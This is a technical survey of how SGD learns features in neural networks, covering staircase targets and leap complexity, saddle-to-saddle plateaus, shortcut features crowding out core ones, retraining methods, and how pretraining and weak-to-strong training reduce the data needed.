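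Weight decay may account for part of the benefit of moderate noise. In the model's formulas, the variance of the weights without data equals the noise temperature divided by the decay rate, so raising the noise while keeping that variance fixed requires stronger decay. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, moderate weight decay also reduced the number of examples needed. Changing the noise and the decay separately would show which is responsible.

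The added noise was also equally strong in all directions, whereas the noise from small batches concentrates in the steep ones, so it is unclear whether reducing the batch size would have the same effect. Göring and colleagues limit their explanation to two-layer networks and sparse tasks. Tasks that need smooth or distributed representations might not benefit from a process that concentrates on a few inputs.

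### When noise only delays learning

In the single-index model, gradient noise increases the number of samples needed but does not change which feature is learned, because the gradient systematically moves the weights only toward the true direction.

Real networks can learn many possible features, but noise still seems to have little influence on which ones they learn when the learning rate is small. Song and colleagues found that SGD and full-batch gradient descent, starting from the same weights, followed nearly the same path through weight space. They did so even though the gradient lay almost entirely inside the dominant subspace in one case and almost entirely outside it in the other. Networks with nearly the same weights compute nearly the same features, so the noise cannot have led these runs to learn different ones.

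The diagonal network suggests why the learning rate η matters. Each step changes the weights in proportion to η but reduces the imbalance in proportion to η². The number of steps needed to move the weights a given distance is roughly proportional to 1/η, so the total reduction in imbalance is proportional to η. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B, which makes the reduction proportional to η/B. With a learning rate ten times smaller and batches ten times larger, noise would have a hundredth as much influence on which solution the network reaches, even if training continued until the loss was equally low.

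## In what order are several features learned?

Most targets contain more than one feature. A network first learns the feature with the clearest signal in the gradient. Which feature that is changes during training, because learning one feature can strengthen the signal of another.

### How one feature makes the next one cheap

Consider two targets on d inputs of ±1, of which only z₁ to z₄ matter:

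- the *staircase* z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the lone parity z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase and the parity depend on the same four inputs, and both contain the product of all four. Linear methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, need about d⁴ samples for either. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) estimates that one-pass SGD needs about d samples for the staircase and about d³ for the parity.

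The difference comes from the way weights help each other grow. As in the simplified product network for parities, each term of the target moves the weight of any input it contains at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the term's other weights. While the weights are small, the shortest term that contains an input therefore has the strongest effect on it. For the staircase, ignoring constants, this gives:

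- growth of w₁ ≈ 1
- growth of w₂ ≈ w₁
- growth of w₃ ≈ w₁w₂
- growth of w₄ ≈ w₁w₂w₃

With d = 10,000, a typical starting weight is 0.01. The table shows the growth rates, assuming each weight stays at that value until its turn and then rises to 0.5.

| Stage | Rate of w₁ | Rate of w₂ | Rate of w₃ | Rate of w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| w₁ has reached 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
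| w₂ has reached 0.5 | | | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| w₃ has reached 0.5 | | | | 0.125 |

For the lone parity, all four weights start growing at the slowest rate, 0.000001, and none can speed up before the others do. Under these equations, without noise, all four weights reach 0.5 in fewer than ten units of time for the staircase and in about 5,000 for the parity.

### The merged-staircase property

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, work out which targets a very wide two-layer network can learn from a number of samples proportional to d. A target has the *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property because every input first appears alone, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it because z₃ and z₄ appear only together.

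The property is necessary because the starting weights shrink as 1/√d. In the limit of large d, the weights on all the relevant inputs start at zero. For the term z₃z₄, the weight on each input can grow only in proportion to the weight on the other, so both stay at zero.

The property is also almost sufficient. Abbe and colleagues prove that the network learns targets with this property except for special choices of the coefficients. One exception is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. By symmetry, a neuron that starts from zero always has equal weights on inputs 1 and 2. The network can't fit the target because swapping these two inputs changes the target but not the neuron's output. Giving z₂ a coefficient of 1.1 breaks the symmetry.

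### The leap

The *leap* L extends this idea to targets in which a term can add several new inputs at once. We order the terms so that the largest number of new inputs in any one term is as small as possible, and that number is the leap. The staircase has leap 1, and the lone parity of four inputs has leap 4. The leap of z₁ + z₂ + z₂z₃z₄ is 2, because z₃ and z₄ first appear in the same term.

For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a new input counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. A single-index model with information exponent p therefore has leap p.

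Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about d^(L-1) samples, or about d if L is 1. Here are three targets that all contain the product of six inputs, written z₁⋯z₆:

| Target | Leap | Samples | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z₆ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁⋯z₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁⋯z₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

Adding one intermediate term reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of a million. A linear method would need about d⁶ samples for all three, or a trillion when d = 100. Targets with leap 2 also need only about d samples, but an extra logarithmic factor puts them outside the merged-staircase theorem.

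The conjecture covers nearly all targets with a fixed number of relevant inputs, and any fully connected network of reasonable size whose starting weights favour no direction. But the proof requires Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network that trains its first layer before its second, with an extra operation after each step to keep the weights bounded. The target's terms must also be nested, so that each contains all the inputs of the previous one, with a leap of at least 2. Under these conditions, the first layer picks out all the relevant inputs after about d^(L-1) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof that the network then fits the whole target applies only when the terms are plain products, as in z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and the activation function is suitable.

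They also prove a lower bound on the number of correlational queries needed. With inputs of ±1, this number grows at least as fast as d^L, which matches SGD's computing time per neuron. For Gaussian inputs, they prove a lower bound of only d^(L/2).

The leap doesn't limit every algorithm. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing samples lowers the number needed to about d^(L/2). *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to several directions, which gives a quantity corresponding to the leap for algorithms that can transform the labels. Changing the loss function can also help, as in the earlier example from Joshi and colleagues, where the target has leap 3.

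### From plateau to plateau

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on 100 inputs, with the target

z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄

The four terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. Both layers were trained together with a constant step size, without the modifications the proof needs. The test error fell in steps, with plateaus between them. Ignoring constants, the theory predicts about 100 samples for the first term, a million each for the next two and 100 million for the last. The network learned the terms in this order and on roughly these time scales, but a run at one value of d can't confirm the exponents.

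Each plateau lies near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The network has already fitted the earlier terms, so they contribute almost nothing to the error. The next term still does, but its gradient is tiny because the weights on its new inputs are tiny. The plateau lasts until those weights have grown.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiment. It uses a step size small enough for the largest leap, which slows down the smaller ones. When the largest leap is 5, a leap of 4 takes d^3.5 steps in the proof, or 10 million at d = 100, instead of a million. Changing the step size between stages removes this slowdown if the leaps increase during training. We don't yet know whether training also moves from saddle to saddle when a large leap comes before a small one.

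Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, reproduce the plateaus with a much simpler model. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, its loss is

½(1 - c₁·b₁·a₁)² + ½(1 - c₂·b₂·a₁·a₂)²

The factors a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the first layer responds to the two inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the output weights of the two terms. Gradient descent updates all four, while c₁ and c₂ are constants. Because a₁ appears in both brackets, fitting the first term also speeds up the second. The constants are smaller for inputs with lower variance, so the order of learning depends on the inputs as well as the target.

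On staircases of up to three terms, the loss of real two-layer networks dropped once per term, at roughly the times the model predicts. This is surprising, since the model is not derived from the network by any rigorous approximation. The predictions are worse for targets on which individual neurons specialize strongly.

### What happens to the features already learned

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) show in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a feature continues to affect training after the network learns it. They study a single-index model whose link function has constant, linear and quadratic parts. The network is very wide, and its output layer trains 1/ε times as fast as its first layer, where ε is small. The network learns the constant part in time about ε·log(1/ε) and the linear part in about √ε·log(1/ε). The quadratic part takes at least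 about ε^(1/4).

For ε = 0.000001 and the coefficients used in the simulations, the formulas give about 0.00009 for the constant part and 0.0035 for the linear part. The scale for the quadratic part is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

The plateau before the linear part occurs because a neuron's overlap with the true direction and its output weight must grow together. The overlap grows at a rate proportional to the output weight, and the output weight changes at a rate proportional to the overlap. Both therefore grow exponentially, but all the overlaps start practically at zero, so the loss hardly changes until the product of the two is large enough.

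Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had earlier predicted when the later parts would be learned by ignoring those already learned. In simulations by Gerbelot and Mourrat, this shortcut made the quadratic part appear much too early. The network has to keep the constant and linear parts correct while it learns the quadratic one. A small fraction of the neurons grow strongly to fit the new part, and the others rearrange to compensate.

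These results assume the population gradient, so they give no sample counts. For the quadratic part, they cover only the beginning of learning. They also describe a different kind of hierarchy from the staircase. Learning the linear part already gives the network a clear overlap with the direction, and later learning mostly refines the function along that direction.

Gradient noise seems not to disrupt such sequences, at least in networks without non-linear activations. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) finds that noise does not fundamentally change how these networks move from saddle to saddle. The noise along a feature's direction peaks before the network fully learns the feature, so in principle it could indicate progress.

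### Many independent features

In a staircase, the features depend on one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study features that don't. Their target is a sum of single-index models along perpendicular directions, all with the same link function but with different strengths:

y = a₁·g(u₁·x) + a₂·g(u₂·x) + a₃·g(u₃·x) + …

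The link function g is even and has an information exponent above 2, so every feature has a long search phase. If g is the Hermite polynomial of degree 4, a neuron that starts with overlap m₀ with a feature of strength a follows approximately

overlap² = 1/(1/m₀² - 8at)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The formula becomes infinite at t = 1/(8a·m₀²), which is when the network learns the feature. The overlap is only 1.4 times its starting value halfway to that time, and 10 times at 99% of the way. A feature with half the strength takes twice as long to learn.

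Ren and colleagues prove that the neurons learn several features instead of all turning towards the strongest one, provided that d is large enough, the starting weights are tiny and both layers train together on the squared error. The pair of neuron and feature with the largest value of a·m₀² finishes first. That feature then stops contributing to the error, so the remaining neurons turn towards other features. A feature can be learned before a slightly stronger one if its starting overlap happens to be larger.

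Although each feature appears abruptly, the total loss can fall smoothly. Suppose the features' strengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At a fixed learning rate, the network learns feature p at a time t proportional to p, and learning it lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/p². The loss from the features not yet learned is then roughly proportional to 1/p, so the total loss falls roughly as 1/t. With a thousand features, the individual drops are too small to see except at the start.

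This could explain *neural scaling laws*, the observation that the loss of large networks falls smoothly as a power of data and computing, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions and found that the loss fell with computing at roughly the predicted rate. But the simulation used the population gradient, so it doesn't test the predicted sample counts. The features of a language model are also unlikely to be independent or to share one link function.

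### The cut-off that a data budget sets

With limited data, the network learns only the features above a certain strength. The number of samples needed to distinguish a feature of strength a from the noise is proportional to 1/a², so a feature half as strong needs four times as many samples. If the strengths again fall as 1/p, feature p needs p² times as many samples as feature 1.

As an example, suppose that feature 1 needs a million samples and that the list of features is very long.

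| Samples | Features learned | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 39% |
| 4 million | 2 | 24% |
| 25 million | 5 | 11% |
| 100 million | 10 | 6% |
| 10 billion | 100 | 0.6% |

With a hundred times more data, the network learns ten times as many features. The cut-off between learned and unlearned features is sharp. If all the starting overlaps were 0.01 and training stops just as the network learns feature 10, the formula gives an overlap of 0.03 with feature 11 and 0.014 with feature 20. For practical purposes, these later features are absent from the network's weights. The number of neurons also limits how many features the network can learn, to about m features for m neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

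The strength of a feature and its place in a staircase can offset each other. For example, in the target 0.1·z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ with d = 100, the first term takes about 10,000 samples to learn, compared with about 100 if its coefficient were 1. Learning z₁z₂z₃z₄ on its own takes about a million. A term that contributes only 1% of the label's variance can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed to learn the main feature.

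### Does SGD prefer what it can learn in increments?

Some researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, expect more broadly that SGD will find solutions it can build from parts that each lower the loss, rather than the simplest solution overall. They call this the *low-hanging fruit prior*, where a prior is a preference among solutions before any data arrive.

Suppose one solution has two parts with 10 parameters each, and another is a single block with 15. The block is simpler because it has fewer parameters in total. But suppose each parameter has two possible settings, and a part or block helps only when all its settings are right. Then finding the two parts one after the other means searching through 2 × 1,024 combinations, compared with 32,768 for the block.

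The theorems on staircases support the claim that whether a function can be learned in increments matters more than how simple it is. The parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone has a shorter description than the staircase that contains it, but at d = 100 SGD needs about 10,000 times as many samples to learn the parity as to learn the staircase.

However, the theorems on the leap compare different targets, whereas the low-hanging fruit prior concerns different solutions for the same data. With independent inputs of ±1, every function can be written as a sum of products of inputs in exactly one way, so all networks that compute the same function have the same leap. Solutions can differ in leap only when several functions fit the training data, for example because an easy feature and a hard one predict the same labels, and the theorems don't cover that case.

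*the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* (2025), a later post, considers parities over an unknown subset of any size. Gaussian elimination can find the subset if the labels have no errors, but methods that rely on noisy averages over the data can't find a typical subset in polynomial time. According to the post, this is because there is no incremental path from partly correct guesses to the right one. It concludes that if training a language model involves problems like this, the model probably doesn't learn the best possible algorithms for them.

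This evidence suggests that large leaps are difficult but still possible, since SGD does learn parities when k is small. The post also extends its argument to every architecture of polynomial size, but the artificial network of Abbe and Sandon is a counterexample.

One commenter called parity "pathological in some sense" and asked how common such problems are in real training data. The post's author agreed that this question is central but was undecided on the answer, replying that most of what we know about human thinking is highly parallel, but the brain may also run long sequential processes that produce no useful partial results. The author also doubted that the proof would extend easily to other tasks, because it relies on different parities being exactly uncorrelated. The author cited the work on leap complexity as a rigorous version for a toy case.

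One commenter asked why the learner can't choose its own examples. With inputs of 0 and 1, an example with a single 1 reveals whether that input belongs to the subset, so d such examples, one for each input, solve the problem. The hardness therefore depends on the inputs being uniformly random. The post predicts that a suitable curriculum of easier examples could make parities learnable, much as the lower terms of a staircase make the higher terms learnable.

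## When does an easy feature crowd out the intended one?

In a staircase, learning an easy feature speeds up the learning of a harder one. But when both features predict the same label, the easy feature can slow the learning of the harder one, because once it explains most of the examples, little error remains to learn from. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can classify most of these images by their background without learning to tell the birds apart.

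The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that agrees with the label on most training examples but doesn't determine it. The bird is the *core feature*, which always agrees with the label. The two features agree on the *majority* of examples and disagree on the *minority*, such as waterbirds on land, so a network that relies on the shortcut gets the minority wrong.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two classes of points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly made it possible to separate the classes by horizontal position alone. A two-layer network with 500 neurons then ignored the vertical position, which it had used before the shift. Once the network could classify every point correctly by horizontal position, the gradient contained too little signal for it to learn anything else.

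### An XOR with a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow this competition step by step in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example has d inputs of ±1. The label is the XOR of inputs 1 and 2, +1 if they differ and -1 if they match. Input 3 equals the label except on a minority fraction f of the examples, and the remaining inputs are random. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network at once, using one-pass SGD on the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels.

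The XOR is a parity of two inputs, which a ReLU network can compute as

½·|x₁ - x₂| - ½·|x₁ + x₂|

using two neurons for each absolute value. The XOR direction for a neuron is therefore x₁ - x₂ if its output weight is positive and x₁ + x₂ if it is negative.

The shortcut has a stronger gradient from the start. For the neuron with 101 equal weights discussed earlier, the gradient entry for each XOR input is 0.040. With a 10% minority, the entry for the shortcut, input 3, is 0.40, because the product of label and input averages 0.8 and half of the examples activate the neuron. The ratio of the shortcut's entry to an XOR input's entry grows as √d.

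Training then goes through three phases. In the first, the signs of the weights align. A neuron supports the shortcut if its output weight and its weight on input 3 have the same sign. The gradient pushes the weight on input 3 towards the sign of the output weight, so a weight that starts with the wrong sign soon crosses zero. With d = 100, a 10% minority and a learning rate of 0.05, this typically takes about five steps.

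Next, the two weights amplify each other, so the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR direction can also grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about √d. After a number of steps proportional to log log d, the sign of the network's output matches input 3 on nearly every example.

The third phase takes up most of training. Under the logistic loss, the push from an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. That probability is 50% at the start, but once the network is 99% confident on the majority, each majority example pushes only a fiftieth as hard. Minority examples push almost twice as hard as at the start, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

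A second effect suppresses the XOR. A ReLU neuron learns about the XOR from examples near its threshold, where inputs 1 and 2 can decide whether it is active. When the weight on input 3 is much larger than the others, that input alone switches the neuron on or off, and hardly any examples remain near the threshold.

### What the theorem covers

Glasgow's *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that roughly d samples are enough for the network to learn the XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that adding the shortcut changes what the network learns from that many samples. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority.

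The theorem requires the minority fraction f to shrink faster than 1/log d. But a lack of minority examples doesn't fully explain the failure to learn the XOR. If f is 1/log² d, a single batch in the theorem contains many more than d minority examples, so a balanced subset of the same data might be large enough to learn the XOR from.

The theorem covers training for about (log d)/(learning rate) steps, which is roughly how long it takes to learn the XOR when it is the only feature. The result does not rule out learning the XOR later.

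LaBonte and Muthukumar also trained a network with 10 neurons on 100 inputs, using a 10% minority and batches of 5,000 examples. All three phases appeared. The shortcut grew exponentially and then more slowly, while the XOR direction remained heavily suppressed. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem, because its settings are far from the theorem's. The theorem requires a width well above log⁵ d, which is about 2,000 for d = 100, and the 10% minority is not far below 1/log d, which is 22%.

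### When the minority does not vanish

In simulations with larger minority fractions, however, the shortcut grew and then partly shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR direction around step 500, after about 2.5 million samples. The neurons split into two groups, one with large weights along the XOR direction and the other with a large weight on the shortcut. The XOR group was larger when the minority was larger. With a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly, although the shortcut never disappeared.

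The shortcut stops growing when the gradient from the minority examples balances the opposing gradient from the majority. If the network relies on input 3 alone, the loss is lowest when its confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, which is 90% for a 10% minority. At that point, the majority and the minority contribute equally to the XOR gradient, and its total strength is 4f(1 - f) times what it would be without a shortcut, where f is the minority fraction.

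LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a formula for when the XOR overtakes the shortcut in an idealized single-neuron model. The table uses this formula with a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, which is typical for their simulation with 100 inputs. Steps are counted from the point where the shortcut stops growing, which training reaches after a few hundred steps with a 10% minority.

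| Minority fraction | XOR gradient relative to no shortcut | Further steps until the XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 340 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 370 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 11,000 |

For any fixed minority fraction, the XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut in this model, but this takes very long when the minority is small. This is consistent with the theorem, where the training run ends before the XOR overtakes the shortcut if the minority fraction vanishes. The times for 25% and 10% are close because the model also multiplies the gradient by the neuron's squared output weight, which is larger when the shortcut is more reliable. In the simulations, separate neurons learn the two features, so this compensation may not occur. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for a constant minority preliminary and do not prove how the full network behaves.

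In the model from *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts in the long run, while SGD with small batches favours core features. This doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, which covers a limited time and very large batches. It suggests another way gradient noise might influence which features a network learns, but only within that model.

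### How simple and how reliable the shortcut is

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied how complex the shortcut was and how often it agreed with the label. The core feature and the shortcut depended on separate groups of inputs. Either both were parities, or both were staircases with their sum rounded to +1 or -1. In a typical experiment, the core feature was a parity of 10 inputs, and the shortcut was a parity of 4 that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network had 100 neurons and trained on fresh examples throughout.

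Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The initial gradients explain part of this. For d = 101, the earlier table gives an entry of 0.00040 for a parity of four inputs and 0.000012 for six. If the smaller parity is a shortcut with 90% agreement, its entry shrinks to 80%, or 0.00032, which is still about 27 times the entry for the larger parity.

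Training time changed little as agreement rose to about 80%, but it increased sharply above that. The factor 4f(1 - f), which Qiu and colleagues had already derived for parities, follows a similar pattern, slowing learning of the core feature by a factor of 1.6 at 80% agreement, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a fixed dataset of tens of thousands of examples, however, strong shortcuts also reduced final performance, so more training doesn't always remove the problem.

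Here too, separate groups of neurons learned the two features. The neurons that later learned the core feature were those that had not responded strongly to the shortcut early in training. Qiu and colleagues saw the same separation in a four-layer network and found signs of it in image classifiers. On Waterbirds, a new output layer relied on 135 neurons to predict the bird type and 72 to predict the background, with only 6 in common.

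When the shortcut agreed with the label on about 60% of examples, it faded as the network learned the core feature. At high agreement, it remained even with a penalty on large weights. This follows from the logistic loss. Suppose the network's output is the sum of a contribution from each feature. With 90% agreement, the shortcut's best contribution is 2.2 before the network learns the core feature. As the core contribution grows, that value falls only to about 1.1, because the shortcut still reduces the loss on nine examples out of ten. With 60% agreement, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A retained shortcut does no harm while the core contribution is large, but it can determine the answer when the core feature is hard to recognize.

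### Fully connected networks and transformers

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with small transformers. Each feature was a parity of an unknown half of its bits, so features with more bits were harder to learn. Paren also varied how often each feature agreed with the label.

Transformers handled features that were often wrong better than MLPs, which tended to memorize the noisy examples. MLPs were better at learning reliable features with many bits, especially with more data. The type of network can therefore affect whether a shortcut crowds out the intended feature.

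One experiment combined five weak features, each correct 60% of the time, with a strong feature that was always correct. A majority vote of the weak features would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network fitted the training set almost perfectly. But when the weak features had 4 or 6 bits, neither type learned to use the strong feature if the strong feature had 10 or more. When the weak features had 2 bits, the networks failed to learn the strong feature once it had 14 or more.

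The simplest shortcuts did the least harm here, contrary to what Qiu and colleagues found. This may be because longer weak features add more random bits, which make memorization easier and the strong feature harder to find. Qiu and colleagues kept the number of inputs fixed when they compared parities.

With fresh examples at every step, the MLPs improved, while the transformers often did worse. Memorization was no longer possible, and without a feature that was both easy and reliable, the transformers sometimes learned almost nothing in 100,000 steps. More data also slowed learning of a single 18-bit feature with no shortcuts present. After 10,000 steps, a transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached 76% test accuracy, but one trained on 80,000 was still at chance. Scaling the number of steps with the dataset size raised the second transformer's accuracy to 100%, so the larger dataset had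 slowed training but had not limited what the transformer could learn.

One experiment used data with only two features: a shortcut that was correct 85% of the time and a second feature whose size and reliability varied. Both types of network used the better feature once they had at least 80,000 examples. The transformers again trained for more steps on larger datasets.

The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used a different learning rate and regularization. All the networks were trained with Adam or a variant, so the comparison doesn't directly test the theory of SGD. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a limit to the transformers' tolerance of noise. If the inputs are noisy, the best predictor for the noisy data can be simpler than the true function, and transformers then tend to learn the simpler function.

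### Retraining on early mistakes

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should reveal the minority of examples where the shortcut fails. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea when the training examples have no labels for the shortcut. The method trains a first network briefly, collects the examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times.

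If the shortcut disagrees with the label on 10% of the training examples and the first network relies only on the shortcut, its mistakes are exactly that 10%. Repeating each of them nine times makes the shortcut agree with the label half the time, so it no longer predicts the label. Repeating them 20 times would reduce the agreement to 31%, and the opposite of the shortcut would become a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the number of repetitions and the length of the first training run on a small validation set with known groups.

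On four image and text tasks, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. This gain closed 75% of the gap to a method that uses group labels for every training example.

The XOR analysis supports the assumption behind the method, but only for part of training. The first network must train until the shortcut dominates, because its earlier mistakes don't reliably identify the minority, and it must stop before the XOR feature becomes as strong as the shortcut. The interval between these two points is long if the minority is very small.

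With staircases, there may be no such interval, because each feature has easy lower-degree terms and the network learns parts of both features at once. Qiu and colleagues tested a shortcut staircase of degree 10 with a core staircase of degree 14, using 60,000 examples. They scored the overlap between the examples flagged as minority and the true minority by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time. If the two sets were equally large, a score of 0.5 would mean that a third of the flagged examples were wrongly flagged.

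Four methods based on early mistakes produced worse final networks than ordinary training. On balanced data, ordinary training reached a correlation of 0.56 with the core feature, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the four methods reached at most 0.28. On a difficult image task, where the core feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was truck or car, ordinary training reached 0.375 and the four methods at most 0.15. Qiu and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks favour these methods because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much easier than the core features.

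### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only the output layer of a trained network. They fit the new layer to a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The layers below must already represent the core feature, but the network doesn't need to learn the shortcut first.

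When separate neurons represent the two features, a new output layer can keep one group and discard the other. In the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the output weights on core neurons were 1.6 times as large as those on shortcut neurons before retraining on balanced data, and 57 times as large afterward. For staircases, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. Retraining also raised the correlation with the core feature on the two tasks where the methods based on early mistakes had failed, from 0.56 to 0.62 on one and from 0.375 to 0.55 on the other. Networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76 and 0.70, so the shortcut had also left the lower layers with a poorer version of the core feature.

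Last-layer retraining should work poorly in the case that the XOR theorem covers, because the XOR directions are still close to their tiny starting size and a new output layer has little to amplify. Retraining on early mistakes suits this case much better, because those mistakes are almost exactly the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained from random weights also fail to learn the core feature on Waterbirds. Most successful tests of last-layer retraining start from a pretrained network, which may represent the core feature before it sees the biased data.

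The balance of the retraining data also matters. Earlier studies reported gains even when the retraining data came from the same unbalanced source as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this with pretrained image and text networks and found no improvement when the two sets had the same balance of groups. They trace the earlier gains mainly to steps such as giving each class equal weight, which can also make the groups more balanced.

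The core feature can also get lost before it reaches the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that early layers of image classifiers contribute to shortcut reliance mostly by encoding the shortcut, while deeper layers contribute mostly by losing the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

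## What changes when training starts from a pretrained network?

When the information exponent is 3 or more, a single randomly initialized neuron uses nearly all its data in the search phase, while its overlap with the true direction is still tiny. A pretrained network whose weights already overlap with the needed direction can skip much of this search. Theorists have calculated how much this reduces the data needed in a few simple models. Experiments on language models also suggest that fine-tuning amplifies directions left by pretraining, but they don't measure the reduction in data.

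### What a starting overlap is worth

Suppose p = 3 and d = 10,000. If the starting overlap is ten times as large, the overlap first doubles in a tenth as many steps at the same step size. The step size can also be ten times as large before the shrinkage from rescaling outweighs the drift. Training therefore needs only a hundredth as many samples, in line with the warm-start formula of Braun and colleagues, which gives about d/m² samples for a starting overlap of m.

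| Starting overlap | Samples for p = 3, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (random) | 100 million |
| 0.03 | 11 million |
| 0.1 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 40,000 |

Pretraining can raise the starting overlap without identifying the true direction. If it narrows the direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, a random vector in that subspace has an overlap of about 1/√s. For s = 100, this is 0.1, which reduces the sample count from 100 million to a million. But if pretraining confines the weights to a subspace at right angles to the true direction, the overlap is zero, which is worse than a random start.

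### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 then outperformed GPT-2 on the same tasks. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization* and suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts from pretraining more salient. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in May 2026, proves that something similar can happen in a two-layer network.

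In its model, the correct output is a sum of single-index functions, one for each task. The strong network has a group of neurons for every task. Pretraining gives it an s-dimensional subspace that contains each task's direction, but doesn't identify the target task's direction within it. The weak network handles only the target task, and its neurons already point almost exactly along the target direction.

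The strong network generates inputs, nearly all of them in the target subspace, and the weak network labels them. The training method clips each label z to a small range, replaces it with z·exp(z) and takes one SGD step per example. Since z·exp(z) = z + z² + …, the new label includes a z² term. For an even link function, this term lowers the exponent from p to 2.

About s^(3/2) samples are then enough. An exponent of 2 in s dimensions would normally require only about s, but occasional inputs from outside the subspace disturb the weights, and the proof has to use smaller steps. For d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4, the counts without constants and logarithms are:

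| Training | Samples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, random start | d³ | 1.1 billion |
| True labels, start in the subspace | d²·s | 130 million |
| Weak labels, inputs from the subspace | s^(3/2) | 1,400 |

The warm-start formula would give d·s², or 17 million, for the middle row. The larger count comes from the proof keeping the small step size that a random start needs.

The middle row is also the theory's estimate of how many labelled examples the weak network needs to find the direction, about 130 million. The strong network needs only 1,400 more samples because its teacher, the weak network, has already learned the direction.

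The theorem doesn't guarantee that the strong network finds the target direction more accurately than the weak one. The strong network's advantage is that it keeps its features for other tasks, which the weak network never had. So the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on the tasks that GPT-2 had labelled.

The guarantee no longer holds in several cases:

- some of the weak network's neurons point away from the target direction
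- more than a fraction of about 1/√s of the inputs, or 9% for s = 128, come from outside the target subspace
- the link function is not even

The proof also covers only the first layer. Refitting the output layer to the weak labels would shrink the output weights of the other tasks to zero, because the labels contain no information about those tasks.

### How ordinary fine-tuning can erase a feature

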